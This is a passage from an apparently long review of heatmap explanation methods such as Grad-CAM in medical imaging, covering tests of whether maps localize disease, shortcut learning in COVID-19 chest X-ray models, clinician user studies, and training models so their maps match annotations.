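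*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tested whether such models depend on the region that a radiologist marked. When the researchers covered the marked finding and repeated the question, only 17% to 28% of the answers changed, depending on the model. Some of the unchanged answers may have relied on disease that was still visible, since each mask covered one box. But many probably did not depend on the marked region, so a faithful heatmap for those answers would not highlight it.

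### Other tests of trustworthiness

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) used a stricter baseline than a random square in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They averaged all the radiologists' annotations from the training and validation images and used this average as the "heatmap" for every patient. It shows where a disease usually occurs and contains no information about the individual patient.

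The researchers tested eight methods on two sets of chest X-rays, one with outlines of pneumothorax and one with boxes around pneumonia. They measured localization by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when a map gives every diseased pixel a higher value than every other pixel.

| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heatmap method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average annotation | 0.142 | 0.465 |
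| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to localize | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI, which builds its map from whole image regions, beat the average annotation. Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from the average annotation on pneumothorax and did worse on pneumonia. Arun and colleagues therefore recommend a segmentation or detection network when the goal is to find the disease.

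They also tested whether a map changes when random weights replace the trained ones, and whether separately trained networks produce similar maps. These are the results for Grad-CAM and XRAI:

| Test | Grad-CAM | XRAI |
|---|---|---|
| Localizes better than the average annotation | Failed on both diseases | Passed on both |
| Changes enough when the weights are random | Passed on both | Failed on both |
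| Similar maps from two copies of one architecture | Passed on pneumonia only | Passed on both |
| Similar maps from two architectures | Passed on pneumonia only | Passed on pneumonia only |

XRAI had the best localization but failed the test of whether its maps depend on what the model has learned. Its regions probably follow visible structures in the X-ray, which would help it match an outline even when the network is untrained.

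The two similarity tests are harder to interpret. Their pass mark, 0.5 on a standard measure of image similarity, is somewhat arbitrary. Two networks can also make equally good predictions from different evidence, and faithful maps should then differ. Arun and colleagues accept that explanations can differ between models, but consider some consistency desirable. They also note that a chest tube can reveal a pneumothorax while lying mostly outside the pneumothorax's outline, so a map that correctly marked the tube would score lower.

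### Bone tumours and lung CT

Small findings are a problem outside chest X-rays too. *Comparative evaluation of explainable vision models for bone tumour detection on radiographs* (Jones Ortega, Memon and colleagues, 2026) compared Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM with expert outlines of bone tumours. The networks reduce a 512-pixel image to a 16 × 16 grid, so each heatmap cell covers 0.39% of the image. About a third of the tumours in the training images were smaller than a single cell, covering less than 0.32% of the radiograph.

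EfficientNet-B3's maps overlapped the tumours substantially more often than those of ConvNeXt-Tiny, the most accurate classifier in the study. Jones Ortega and colleagues state that their scores measure spatial agreement, not faithfulness or clinical reliability.

Grad-CAM localizes findings poorly on chest X-rays, but it can do much better on lung CT. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a mean IoU of 0.72 and a pointing-game score of 91% for Grad-CAM on 912 images. The highest IoU that Saporta and colleagues' radiologists reached on any finding was also 0.72, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Grad-CAM missed or barely highlighted the lesion in only three to five of the CT images, typically those with very small or faint nodules.

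### Asking clinicians whether a map looks right

Outlines take a long time to draw, so some researchers ask clinicians to rate the heatmaps instead. In *PulmoX-Net*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a CNN to sort chest X-rays into nine categories. Clinicians rated 100 of its Grad-CAM maps for clinical plausibility, with an average score of 4.39 out of 5. They judged that 95% of the maps at least partly matched the expected abnormality and that 9% showed attention to artefacts.

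All 100 maps that the clinicians rated came from images the network had classified correctly. Its test accuracy was 89.23%, so this excluded about 145 of the 1,347 test images. Selecting maps this way can make them look more accurate, because a correct prediction is more likely to be based on the disease. In Chapagai and colleagues' study, the DenseNet's hit rate on CheXpert was 68.7% for findings it had correctly flagged, compared with 54.1% for all outlined findings. But the transformer's hit rate was lower for the findings it flagged (15.1% against 36.8%). Saporta and colleagues also limited their main IoU results to findings that the model had detected, so that classification errors would not lower the maps' scores.

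Without the wrong predictions, we also can't tell whether a plausible map is a sign of a correct prediction. Suppose maps of correct predictions have an average rating of 4.4. If maps of wrong predictions average 2, a low rating is a useful warning of an error, but if they also average 4.4, the ratings don't help identify errors. A sample containing only correct predictions would average 4.4 in both cases.

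*Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* reports a far worse rating for randomly selected heatmaps. A radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps from a 3D ResNet without knowing which method had produced them. Only 37 marked the slice that contained the lesion, and none accurately marked the lesion's core. Random selection is only one possible reason for the contrast with PulmoX-Net, because finding a lesion's core in a 3D scan is also a much harder test than looking plausible on an X-ray.

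Chapagai and colleagues tested whether plausible maps accompany correct predictions. For each finding that a model flagged, they divided the share of heat that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied. They measured how well this ratio separated correct flags from false alarms, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Test images | DenseNet: heat on the chest | DenseNet: confidence |
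|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| CheXpert | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi hospitals | 0.618 | 0.685 |

At the first two sites, the maps for false alarms were just as concentrated on the chest as those for correct flags. In Hanoi, the share of heat on the chest did help tell the two apart, but the model's confidence helped more. There, 56.6% of the DenseNet's flags were false alarms. Keeping the more confident half of the flags lowered that to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most heat on the chest lowered it to 50.3%.

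The ratio is a cruder measure than a clinician's judgement, because heat on the wrong part of the lung still counts as heat on the chest. But it measures nearly the same thing as one of the questions in the PulmoX-Net review, where 93% of the maps focused at least partly on the lungs or chest. To test whether the clinicians' ratings can detect errors, Wu and colleagues would need to include maps from the misclassified images without telling the clinicians which ones they were.

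## Heatmaps as reassurance in COVID-19 imaging

In 2020, researchers wrote hundreds of papers on models for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays and CT scans. Some researchers included a few heatmaps that highlighted the lungs and took them as a sign that the model had learned to recognise the disease. Other teams then found that much of such models' accuracy could come from differences between the image collections used.

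### Patients from one source, controls from another

Few X-rays of COVID-19 patients were public in early 2020. Most papers used a GitHub collection of images gathered from scientific papers and websites. Researchers got their X-rays of people without COVID-19 from older, much larger collections.

Several teams reused COVIDx, for example, a dataset whose creators combined five public collections into 13,975 X-rays, of which 358 showed COVID-19. All the normal X-rays came from one collection, released for a Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) competition, while the COVID-19 images came from the other four.

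Suppose every normal X-ray comes from one collection and has a small "L" in the corner, while every COVID-19 X-ray comes from another and has the word "LEFT". A model can then reach 100% accuracy by recognising the marker. It will do just as well on test images from the same collections, so the test doesn't reveal the shortcut. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, call this nearly the worst case, because any consistent difference between the collections predicts the label perfectly.

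In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) reviewed 61 papers and found that 16 used X-rays of children aged one to five as controls. A model trained on those images and on images of adult COVID-19 patients may only be distinguishing children from adults.

Roberts and colleagues also warn of "Frankenstein datasets", which people assemble from existing datasets and release under a new name. Two of them can contain the same images, so a team that trains on one and tests on the other may be testing on its own training data. In one of the 61 papers, the test data presented as outside data included both training datasets.

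### The heatmaps and the claims based on them

COVID-Net, one of the first open-source models for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays, was trained on the COVIDx dataset and classified 93.3% of its test images correctly. Wang, Lin and Wong (2020), in *COVID-Net*, examined it with GSInquire, which is not a CAM method and is part of the system they had used to design the network. The paper shows maps for several COVID-19 patients, with the areas marked as critical mostly in the lungs, but names no outside reader who judged them. Wang, Lin and Wong reported having validated that the network was not relying on symbols, artefacts or features outside the body. They had also cropped off the top 8% of every image to remove text. They described the model as far from ready for production.

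*On the Use of Deep Learning for Imaging-Based COVID-19 Detection* (2021) shows Grad-CAM maps for four X-rays, all from COVID-19 patients. The heat is over the lungs, and the paper concludes that "we can be confident" that the model relies on the relevant regions. *Human-level COVID-19 diagnosis from low-dose CT scans* (2022) draws a similar conclusion from Grad-CAM maps of three CT slices.

*Fine-Tuning Convolutional Neural Networks for COVID-19 Detection from Chest X-ray Images* (2021) shows Grad-CAM maps for two positive and two negative X-rays, chosen at random. On the positive images the heat was in the chest, but on the negative images it was near the edges. The model may have recognised the negative images by their borders. The paper says only that the reason for this difference deserves further investigation.

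### Hiding the lungs

Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, tested whether a network could identify an X-ray's source when signs of disease were hidden. They used no heatmaps. They resized X-rays from four collections to 360 pixels on the shorter side, then blacked out a central square 300 pixels wide, which hid most of the lungs. They trained AlexNet to identify each image's collection.

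The AUROCs for distinguishing the COVID-19 collection from each of the other three were 0.928, 0.987 and 0.993. A model trained on a mixture of these collections could therefore appear to detect COVID-19 very well even if the images showed hardly any of the lungs.

In a second experiment, Maguolo and Nanni trained the network to separate the COVID-19 collection from two of the others, then tested it on unseen COVID-19 images and the collection they had left out. The AUROC fell to between 0.36 and 0.68. A fair test should give about 0.5 when the lungs are hidden, so leaving out a whole collection removed much of the unfair advantage. The lowest scores came from the collection of children's X-rays, which looked so unlike the training controls that the network tended to label them as COVID-19.

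These experiments show that a shortcut was available, but not that any published model had used it.

### New hospitals and swapped markers

DeGrave and colleagues, whose study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021, trained models in the manner of the published ones and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals. They used two datasets, and DeGrave and colleagues report these results for a DenseNet-121:

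| COVID-19 images for training | Control images for training | AUROC, same sources | AUROC, the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub collection | One US hospital | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Several hospitals in the Valencia region | One hospital in Valencia | 0.995 | 0.70 |

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so the first model lost about half of its advantage over chance and the second about 60%. In the Valencia dataset, 58% of the COVID-19 images were front-to-back views, which are common for patients too ill for the standard position, compared with 5% of the controls. The dataset had this imbalance even though all its images came from one region, which should have made it the safer one.

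The team ruled out two other explanations for the gap. Simpler models also did much worse on the other dataset, and the gap remained when they counted Valencia patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on the X-ray.

To find out what the models were using, DeGrave and colleagues drew maps with expected gradients, a pixel-level method that averages integrated gradients over many reference images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. Some highlighted arrows, the edges of the image or the diaphragm.

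The team then edited the X-rays to test these features. Replacing the marker in a control image with one from a COVID-19 image raised the model's probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to almost 50%. The reverse swap lowered the probability for the COVID-19 image only from above 99.99% to 98.8%, so other features also supported that prediction. Both changes were significantly larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. In another control image, the team moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they tend to appear in the COVID-19 images. This raised the probability from about 0.001% to 0.8%.

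They also trained a generative network to make control X-rays look like COVID-19 X-rays, and the reverse. The network changed the haziness of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but also the markers and image borders. The classifiers usually assigned the altered images to the new class.

Testing a model at a new hospital can fail to expose some shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the X-ray view in both datasets. If the proportion of men is higher among COVID-19 patients than among controls at both hospitals, a model can use sex as a clue at both. The team judged that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of disease, but they did not calculate how much of the rest came from shortcuts. They also built the models themselves, so the results do not show how much COVID-Net relied on markers.

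### Keeping only the lungs

Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19*, removed everything except the lungs. They trained three CNNs to sort X-rays into COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal, using either whole images or the lungs alone. They also trained the networks to name the source collection. These are the best F1 scores:

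| Task | Whole X-ray | Lungs only |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise COVID-19 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Recognise the source | 0.93 | 0.78 |

When the networks were given only the lungs, they performed worse on COVID-19 but could still often recognise an image's source. They may have done this partly by recognising the disease, because most COVID-19 images were from one collection and most normal images from another. Arias-Londoño, Gómez-García and Moro-Velázquez (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence applied to chest X-Ray images*, also found that isolating the lungs lowered performance. On more than 79,500 X-rays, their lungs-only model was the least accurate of three versions, at 91.5%, but they considered it the most explainable.

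Teixeira and colleagues also trained on COVID-19 images from one source and tested on those from others, again using only the lungs. The best average F1 score was 0.74, which they took as evidence that the model was recognising COVID-19 and not the source. But the test can't rule out source recognition, because most of the controls in both training and testing came from the same RSNA collection. By the paper's image counts, a model that labelled everything from outside that collection as COVID-19 would have scored 0.84, or 0.90 with the training and test sources swapped.

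### A review of the field

Roberts and colleagues started with 2,212 papers and preprints from January to early October 2020. They reviewed in detail the 61 that documented their methods well enough, and judged that none described a model of potential clinical use. At least 54 had a high risk of bias in some part of the study. Of the 37 deep-learning papers, 29 did not test their models on data from an outside source.

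These problems were in the data and the testing, so a heatmap could not have fixed them. Roberts and colleagues still recommend methods such as saliency maps, which include CAM maps, as necessary for adoption in clinics.

### Why heat over the lungs did not rule out a shortcut

The cells in a Grad-CAM heatmap are too large to separate the lungs from everything near them. The top of a lung and a marker beside the shoulder can fall in the same cell, and even a cell over the middle of a lung can contain information from outside the lung.

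A few example heatmaps are weak evidence about a whole test set. If a model relies on the lungs in 70% of images and on a marker in the rest, and its heatmaps are perfectly faithful, four images chosen at random will all have heat over the lungs 24% of the time. Researchers who choose the images themselves can easily find four that do.

Heatmaps made only for COVID-19 patients can miss a shortcut that depends on the controls. For example, a model might learn to label an X-ray as COVID-19 unless it has the marker used in the control collection. The COVID-19 images lack that marker, so their heatmaps can't highlight it and may be hottest over the lungs. To see the marker, researchers would need a heatmap for the "normal" class on a control image.

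The shortcut can also be inside the lungs. A child's lungs differ from an adult's, and the sharpness and contrast of an image affect the lungs as well as the background. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) found that sharpness and contrast differed between the COVID-19 and control images in COVIDx. If a model uses such a difference, a faithful heatmap could highlight the lungs.

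When a shortcut is spread over the whole image, rescaling can hide it. Suppose image sharpness adds 5 to every cell of a 4 × 4 map, and signs of disease add 1 to two cells over the lungs. Sharpness then contributes 80 of the 82 units in the map. Some software subtracts the lowest value before rescaling, which removes the 5 from every cell and leaves heat only in the two lung cells. The model then appears to have relied entirely on the lungs, even though most of the total came from sharpness.

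### When heatmaps revealed the problem

Teixeira and colleagues also used Grad-CAM, but their maps exposed a shortcut. They warned that authors may pick individual examples to support a particular result, so they made Grad-CAM and LIME maps for all 519 test images and combined them by class. For the networks trained on whole X-rays, much of the heat was in the top corners, where annotations usually appear. Individual Grad-CAM maps also highlighted the text. Teixeira and colleagues suggest that the label "AP Portable" was one clue, because hospitals use portable machines for patients who cannot stand.

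The maps from the lungs-only networks were mostly hot over the lungs. This is weak evidence that those networks had learned the disease, because the rest of each image was blank and the source was still recognisable.

DeGrave and colleagues used their maps to decide which features to edit. They also checked the maps on 100 X-rays and found that replacing the 10% of pixels ranked most important changed the model's output significantly more than replacing random pixels. They argue that researchers should explain a model in this way before hospitals use it.

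Researchers can swap or remove a marker that a heatmap highlights, but heat on the lungs is harder to follow up because both signs of disease and many shortcuts can produce it.

### Checks that would have caught it

Several checks could have exposed these shortcuts, and most need no heatmap:

- List the source of every image by class. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek advise that every participating hospital should supply both positive and negative images.
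- Hide the lungs, retrain the model and repeat the test. If it still scores well above chance, the data contain a shortcut.
- Test the model at new hospitals, and compare patients of the same sex and similar age whose X-rays show the same view.
- Run the model on X-rays from before the pandemic, as Roberts and colleagues recommend. Every positive result is then a false alarm.
- Train a separate detector to look for differences in sharpness or contrast between the classes. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found neither shortcut in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.
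- Draw heatmaps for a random sample of every class, including wrong predictions. Then edit the highlighted features and compare the effect with that of random edits.

It is unclear how far practice has improved since 2021. *COVID-19 and beyond* (2023) still presents selected Grad-CAM maps as a way to validate a COVID-19 model's predictions. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Diagnostic Technologies* (2025) says that AI systems give clinicians reliable support for their decisions by highlighting lesions.

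## How heatmaps affect the people who read them

A heatmap can make people trust a model more, help them notice when it is wrong, or improve the decisions they make with it. One of these effects can occur without the others. Suppose a doctor accepts 70% of a model's correct predictions and 70% of its wrong ones. When she rejects a prediction, she relies on her own diagnosis, which is right 60% of the time. Heatmaps then raise both acceptance rates to 90%. The table shows how many of 100 decisions would be correct.

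| | Doctor accepts 70% | Doctor accepts 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Model right in 80 of 100 cases | 74 | 78 |
| Model right in 40 of 100 cases | 46 | 42 |

The doctor's trust rises in both rows, but she is no better at spotting errors. Her decisions improve with the good model and get worse with the bad one. A study that uses only an accurate model can therefore find that decisions improve, even if heatmaps make doctors less critical.

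### The user studies in the Grad-CAM paper

Selvaraju and colleagues tested Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, in two user studies. In the first, online workers saw visualizations of images that each contained two kinds of object, and said which kind the visualization depicted. They were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, 44% with guided backpropagation alone, and 53% with deconvolution, another pixel-level method. Guessing would be right half the time, so even the best maps were often hard to read.

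The second study, on trust, compared VGG-16 with the weaker AlexNet. Average precision on the PASCAL VOC photographs was 79% for VGG-16 and 69% for AlexNet. The team kept only images that both networks had classified correctly, so the visualizations were the only clue to which network was better. The 54 workers saw one visualization from each network and rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 (AlexNet clearly more reliable) to +2 (VGG-16 clearly more reliable). The average rating was +1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and +1.00 with guided backpropagation alone.

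People favoured the stronger network, VGG-16, but most of that preference was present without Grad-CAM. Because the study compared only two networks, it can't show whether people recognised better evidence or just preferred the look of VGG-16's maps. It also didn't test whether heatmaps help people notice errors, because every prediction was correct.

### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

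In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) compared Grad-CAM with three other explanation methods in 19 studies, each with 50 online workers. They hid the names of the predicted classes to stop participants from relying on their own knowledge.

In one task, participants saw a photograph and the heatmap for a single prediction, and judged whether the prediction was right. These are the results for Grad-CAM:

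| Photographs | Right predictions judged right | Wrong predictions judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |

In a study by Kim and colleagues, participants believed most of the wrong predictions, which the researchers call confirmation bias. We can't tell how much of this belief the heatmaps caused, because the study had no group without them. The class names were hidden, so such a group would have had nothing to judge.

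In the main task, participants saw heatmaps for four possible classes and chose the class they thought was correct. They also guessed which class the model had predicted. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time on each question.

| Photographs and question | Model was right | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Birds: which class is correct? | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Birds: which class did the model predict? | 69.2% | 53.6% |
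| ImageNet: which class is correct? | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| ImageNet: which class did the model predict? | 48.0% | 35.6% |

When the model misclassified a bird, participants could often tell which species it had chosen, but they identified the correct species about as often as they would have by guessing. They tended to find the heatmap for the model's chosen species the most convincing. Following that heatmap leads to the model's answer, whether or not it is correct. A faithful heatmap shows the model's evidence for its answer even when the answer is wrong, so this is not necessarily a fault in the heatmap.

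Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between participants' confidence and how well a map matched the object, whether they measured the match by the pointing game, the share of heat inside the object or intersection over union.

Participants still valued explanations. Across all four methods, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was more accurate, by an average of 6.2% for low-risk uses and 10.9% for high-risk ones. They required a larger gain where errors would do more harm, even though the explanations had given them little help in finding errors.

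Most participants knew little about machine learning, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks were far from real use. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE for asking people for fine-grained ratings of vague concepts, which vary greatly from person to person. This criticism concerns HIVE's use with prototype methods, which compare parts of an image with stored examples, and it matters less for the task of choosing among four heatmaps.

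Uninformative explanations can make people worse at predicting a classifier's decisions than no explanation at all. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment with this result, in which people studied a classifier's decisions in three short training sessions and took a test after each. One scenario, with 242 participants, used a classifier that distinguishes wolves from huskies.

### Doubting a prediction when the heat is in the wrong place

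Doctors could distrust any prediction whose heatmap highlights the wrong part of the image. In *Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning*, a study of breast ultrasound, the researchers told radiologists that a prediction might be unreliable if the heat extended beyond the edges of the tumour or if the map was mostly blue.

Such a rule works only if wrong predictions tend to have different heatmaps from right ones. In the chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues, the concentration of heat on the chest did not reliably indicate whether a positive finding was correct. They also tested whether this measure could improve an error detector based on the model's confidence. Their results rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 at any of the three sites, on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1.

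For the DenseNet, adding the heatmap measure lowered the detector's score in Hanoi by 0.023. At the training hospital, among predictions with similar confidence, those with more concentrated heat were slightly more likely to be wrong, whereas in Hanoi more concentrated heat was a sign of a correct prediction. A rule that a doctor learned at one hospital could therefore mislead her at another. But Chapagai and colleagues did not test human readers, and a radiologist might notice details that their measure misses.

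A heatmap that only divides the class score among parts of the image, as CAM's does, is not independent evidence that the score is right.

Heatmaps may be more informative in other tasks. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports that the entropy of Grad-CAM maps, a measure of how spread out the heat is, differed between correct and incorrect predictions. In 86.7% of their evaluations, experts in the same study said they trusted the model more after seeing the explanation. The paper warns that expert agreement cannot show that the maps are faithful.

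### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether image heatmaps keep a bad model from misleading clinicians. The researchers recruited hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They randomly assigned 226 of them to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

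Each clinician assessed nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two cases had no AI prediction, to measure baseline accuracy, and six had predictions from either a standard model or one that the researchers had deliberately biased.

Clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above the baseline when they saw the standard model's predictions with explanations. It fell 11.3 points below the baseline when they saw the biased model's predictions, and explanations did not significantly reduce this drop.

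The 4.4-point rise reflects both the predictions and the explanations, so it does not show how much the heatmaps contributed. The result for the biased model is more relevant to safety, because researchers often present heatmaps as a way for clinicians to catch such a model. Random assignment makes this result strong evidence that these explanations were not a dependable safeguard. But the clinicians assessed written cases in a survey, and might be more careful with real patients.

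### A lung CT study with nearly perfect readers

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a much more favourable result. Three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, a drop from about 30 errors per radiologist to about one. Their reading time fell by about 25%.

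The radiologists made fewer errors when they had the heatmaps, but the design leaves several possible reasons:

- **A second look.** Every radiologist read the images without heatmaps first. They may have remembered some images or noticed something they had missed, and a second reading is likely to be faster anyway. The paper does not describe a random order or a waiting period between the readings.
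- **The model's prediction.** The paper describes no condition in which radiologists saw the prediction without the heatmap. A heatmap can give away the prediction, for example by showing a red patch on a suspected tumour. The paper reports test accuracies of 99.5% and 99.9% for its leading models, so a radiologist who simply copied their answers would score about as well as the radiologists did with Grad-CAM.
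- **The heatmap itself.** It may have drawn attention to a nodule that the radiologist had overlooked.

The study also can't show whether heatmaps protect against errors, because such an accurate model would make very few. The radiologists probably read images from few patients too. The test and validation sets each contain 912 images from 24 patients, so if the radiologists read either set, they saw about 38 images per patient.

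*Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* used a similar design, in which six intensive-care doctors read each X-ray unaided, then immediately read it again with the AI's heatmap. Comparing the two readings measures the combined effect of a second look and the AI's help. To isolate the heatmap's effect, researchers need to compare readers who see only the prediction with readers who also see the heatmap.

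### Comparing explanations with predictions alone

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* compared explainable AI with AI predictions alone. Radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to X-rays with and without lesions, was 83.8% with explainable AI and 79.1% with predictions alone. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.1 to 8.3 percentage points.

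Both groups detected 90.4% of disease, so the gain must have come from fewer false alarms. The balanced accuracy figures imply that the false alarm rate fell from about 32% to 23%. This is good evidence that explanations can improve decisions, though it doesn't show that they help radiologists find lesions they would otherwise miss.

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Several of the studies they describe found little or no benefit from heatmaps:

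- Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with predictions and SmoothGrad maps, which are pixel-level heatmaps. The last increase was not statistically significant, although the readers had already seen the scans twice. Of the decisions they changed because of the maps, 31% were changes for the worse.
- Forty-five emergency physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM maps while treating patients with possible COVID-19. They did not change their diagnoses.
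- Ninety-two radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heatmaps did not reduce their reliance on wrong AI suggestions, even with added numerical information. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so the failure was not due to an unfaithful heatmap method.

Not every result was negative. A study at three centres, which used Grad-CAM while grading narrowed neck arteries, found a significant improvement in diagnosis.

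Across all types of explanation, Ud Din and colleagues counted the effects that studies had measured explicitly:

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions or diagnostic accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Protection against AI errors | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The evidence on decisions is weaker than the count suggests, even though the first two rows look similar. The review includes studies that compared heatmap users with readers who had no AI at all, so some positive results may come from the AI's predictions rather than the heatmaps. In the best-designed studies, heatmaps rarely improved accuracy. Ratings of trust or usefulness cannot replace a test of readers' decisions, and neither can clinicians' ratings of whether a map looks plausible.

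Radiologists who used heatmaps to look for prostate lesions trusted the AI less, because the maps located the lesions poorly. Their distrust may have been a sensible reaction to the maps, but it could also lead a radiologist to reject a correct prediction.

Recent studies have done little to settle how heatmaps affect readers. Of the 51 studies in the review, 23 appeared in 2025, but 33 involved ten or fewer clinicians. Only one, from 2022, randomly assigned participants to separate groups and calculated the necessary sample size in advance. Its participants were not medical experts. The review does not include Jabbour and colleagues' experiment.

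In one of the 2025 studies, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with the help of increasingly detailed AI explanations, including maps of the tumour's location. They were less accurate with the detailed explanations than with the simplest AI output.

Of the two studies that found protection against AI errors, one showed clinicians the evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed them similar cases. Neither relied on ordinary heatmaps. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that these formats work better because clinicians have to compare alternatives instead of just looking at a highlighted region.

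## Training a model so that its map matches human evidence

If a boat classifier's heatmap marks the water, one response is to retrain the classifier until the map marks the boat. Researchers do this by adding a term to the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible:

loss = classification loss + λ × mismatch between heatmap and annotation

The setting λ controls how strongly the map influences training. At 0, the map has no effect, and at a very high value the network may become less accurate as its map improves. The annotations are needed only during training, so the finished model runs at its usual speed on new images.

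If retraining moves the heatmap's highlighted area onto the boat, the network may have started to use the boat to classify the image, or it may have learned only to produce a different map.

### Training through a gradient

Training adjusts each weight according to how the loss changes with that weight. This works for the mismatch term because Grad-CAM calculates its map from activations and gradients, and both depend on the network's weights.

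Suppose a cell over the water has an activation of a = 1, and the later layers compute the score as v × ReLU(u × a), with u = 2 and v = 3. The gradient of the score at that cell is u × v = 6, so the cell's heat is also 6. Reducing the heat through training requires the rate at which the gradient changes with each weight. For u, that rate is v = 3, so lowering u by 0.1 lowers the heat by 0.3. This rate is a second derivative because it is the derivative of a gradient. One backward pass makes the map, and another works back through that calculation.

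If a network ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, software can compute the map for its last feature maps directly from the classifier's weights, so training the map requires only first derivatives.

A simple implementation makes an extra backward pass for every image. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, instead sum the target logits of all the images in a batch and make one backward pass from the sum. If each logit depends only on its own image's feature maps, this gives the same gradients as separate passes. With this method, the map term added at most 5% overhead to training ResNet-18, but 30% to 73% for five other networks.

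### Masks and boxes

*Tell Me Where to Look* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced GAIN, which adds two terms to the classification loss. The first penalizes any class score that remains after hiding the hot region of the Grad-CAM map, which pushes the map to cover everything that supports the class. The second applies only to images with a mask, and penalizes the squared difference between the map and the mask.

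They trained networks on PASCAL VOC 2012 and tested them on 50 photographs of boats without water and 50 of water without boats:

| Training | Boat without water | Water without boat | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42% | 30% | 36% |
| GAIN without masks | 48% | 62% | 55% |
| GAIN with 9 boat masks | 64% | 68% | 66% |
| GAIN with 78 boat masks | 84% | 84% | 84% |

The ordinary network predicted a boat in 70% of the pictures that showed only water. GAIN without masks lowered that share to 38%, probably because it made the network rely on the boat as well as the water. Recognition of boats on land improved much more when GAIN used masks.

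GradMask, which Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019) proposed for medical images, penalizes gradients at input pixels outside a lesion's outline. With 64 or 128 training images, the average test AUROC rose from 0.809 to 0.836 on a liver dataset and by about 0.01 on two others. On brain tumours, the average fell from 0.826 to 0.798.

A box is quicker to draw than a mask, but it can contain background. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) therefore proposed the energy loss in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*. This loss falls as a larger share of the map's heat lies inside the box. If a box covers four cells and the boat fills two of them, a map with heat only on the boat has 100% of its heat in the box, so the energy loss cannot fall any further. An older loss, which compares the map with the box cell by cell, would still push heat into the two background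 cells.

In Rao and colleagues' comparison of four losses, the energy loss gave the best balance between classification and the share of heat in the box. The cell-by-cell loss gave the best IoU, as expected, because it trains the map to fill the box. Training with boxes on only 25 images, or 1% of the VOC 2007 training set, raised the share of heat in the boxes by up to 23 percentage points, while the F1 score fell by 0.3 points. Making the boxes 50% larger barely affected results with the energy loss but clearly worsened those with the cell-by-cell loss.

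### Human attention

Some annotations mark the parts of an image that people looked at, rather than outlining an object. *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) used such annotations for visual question answering, where a model answers a written question about an image. People made these annotations by sharpening parts of a blurred image until they could answer the question. The annotations covered about 6% of the training data.

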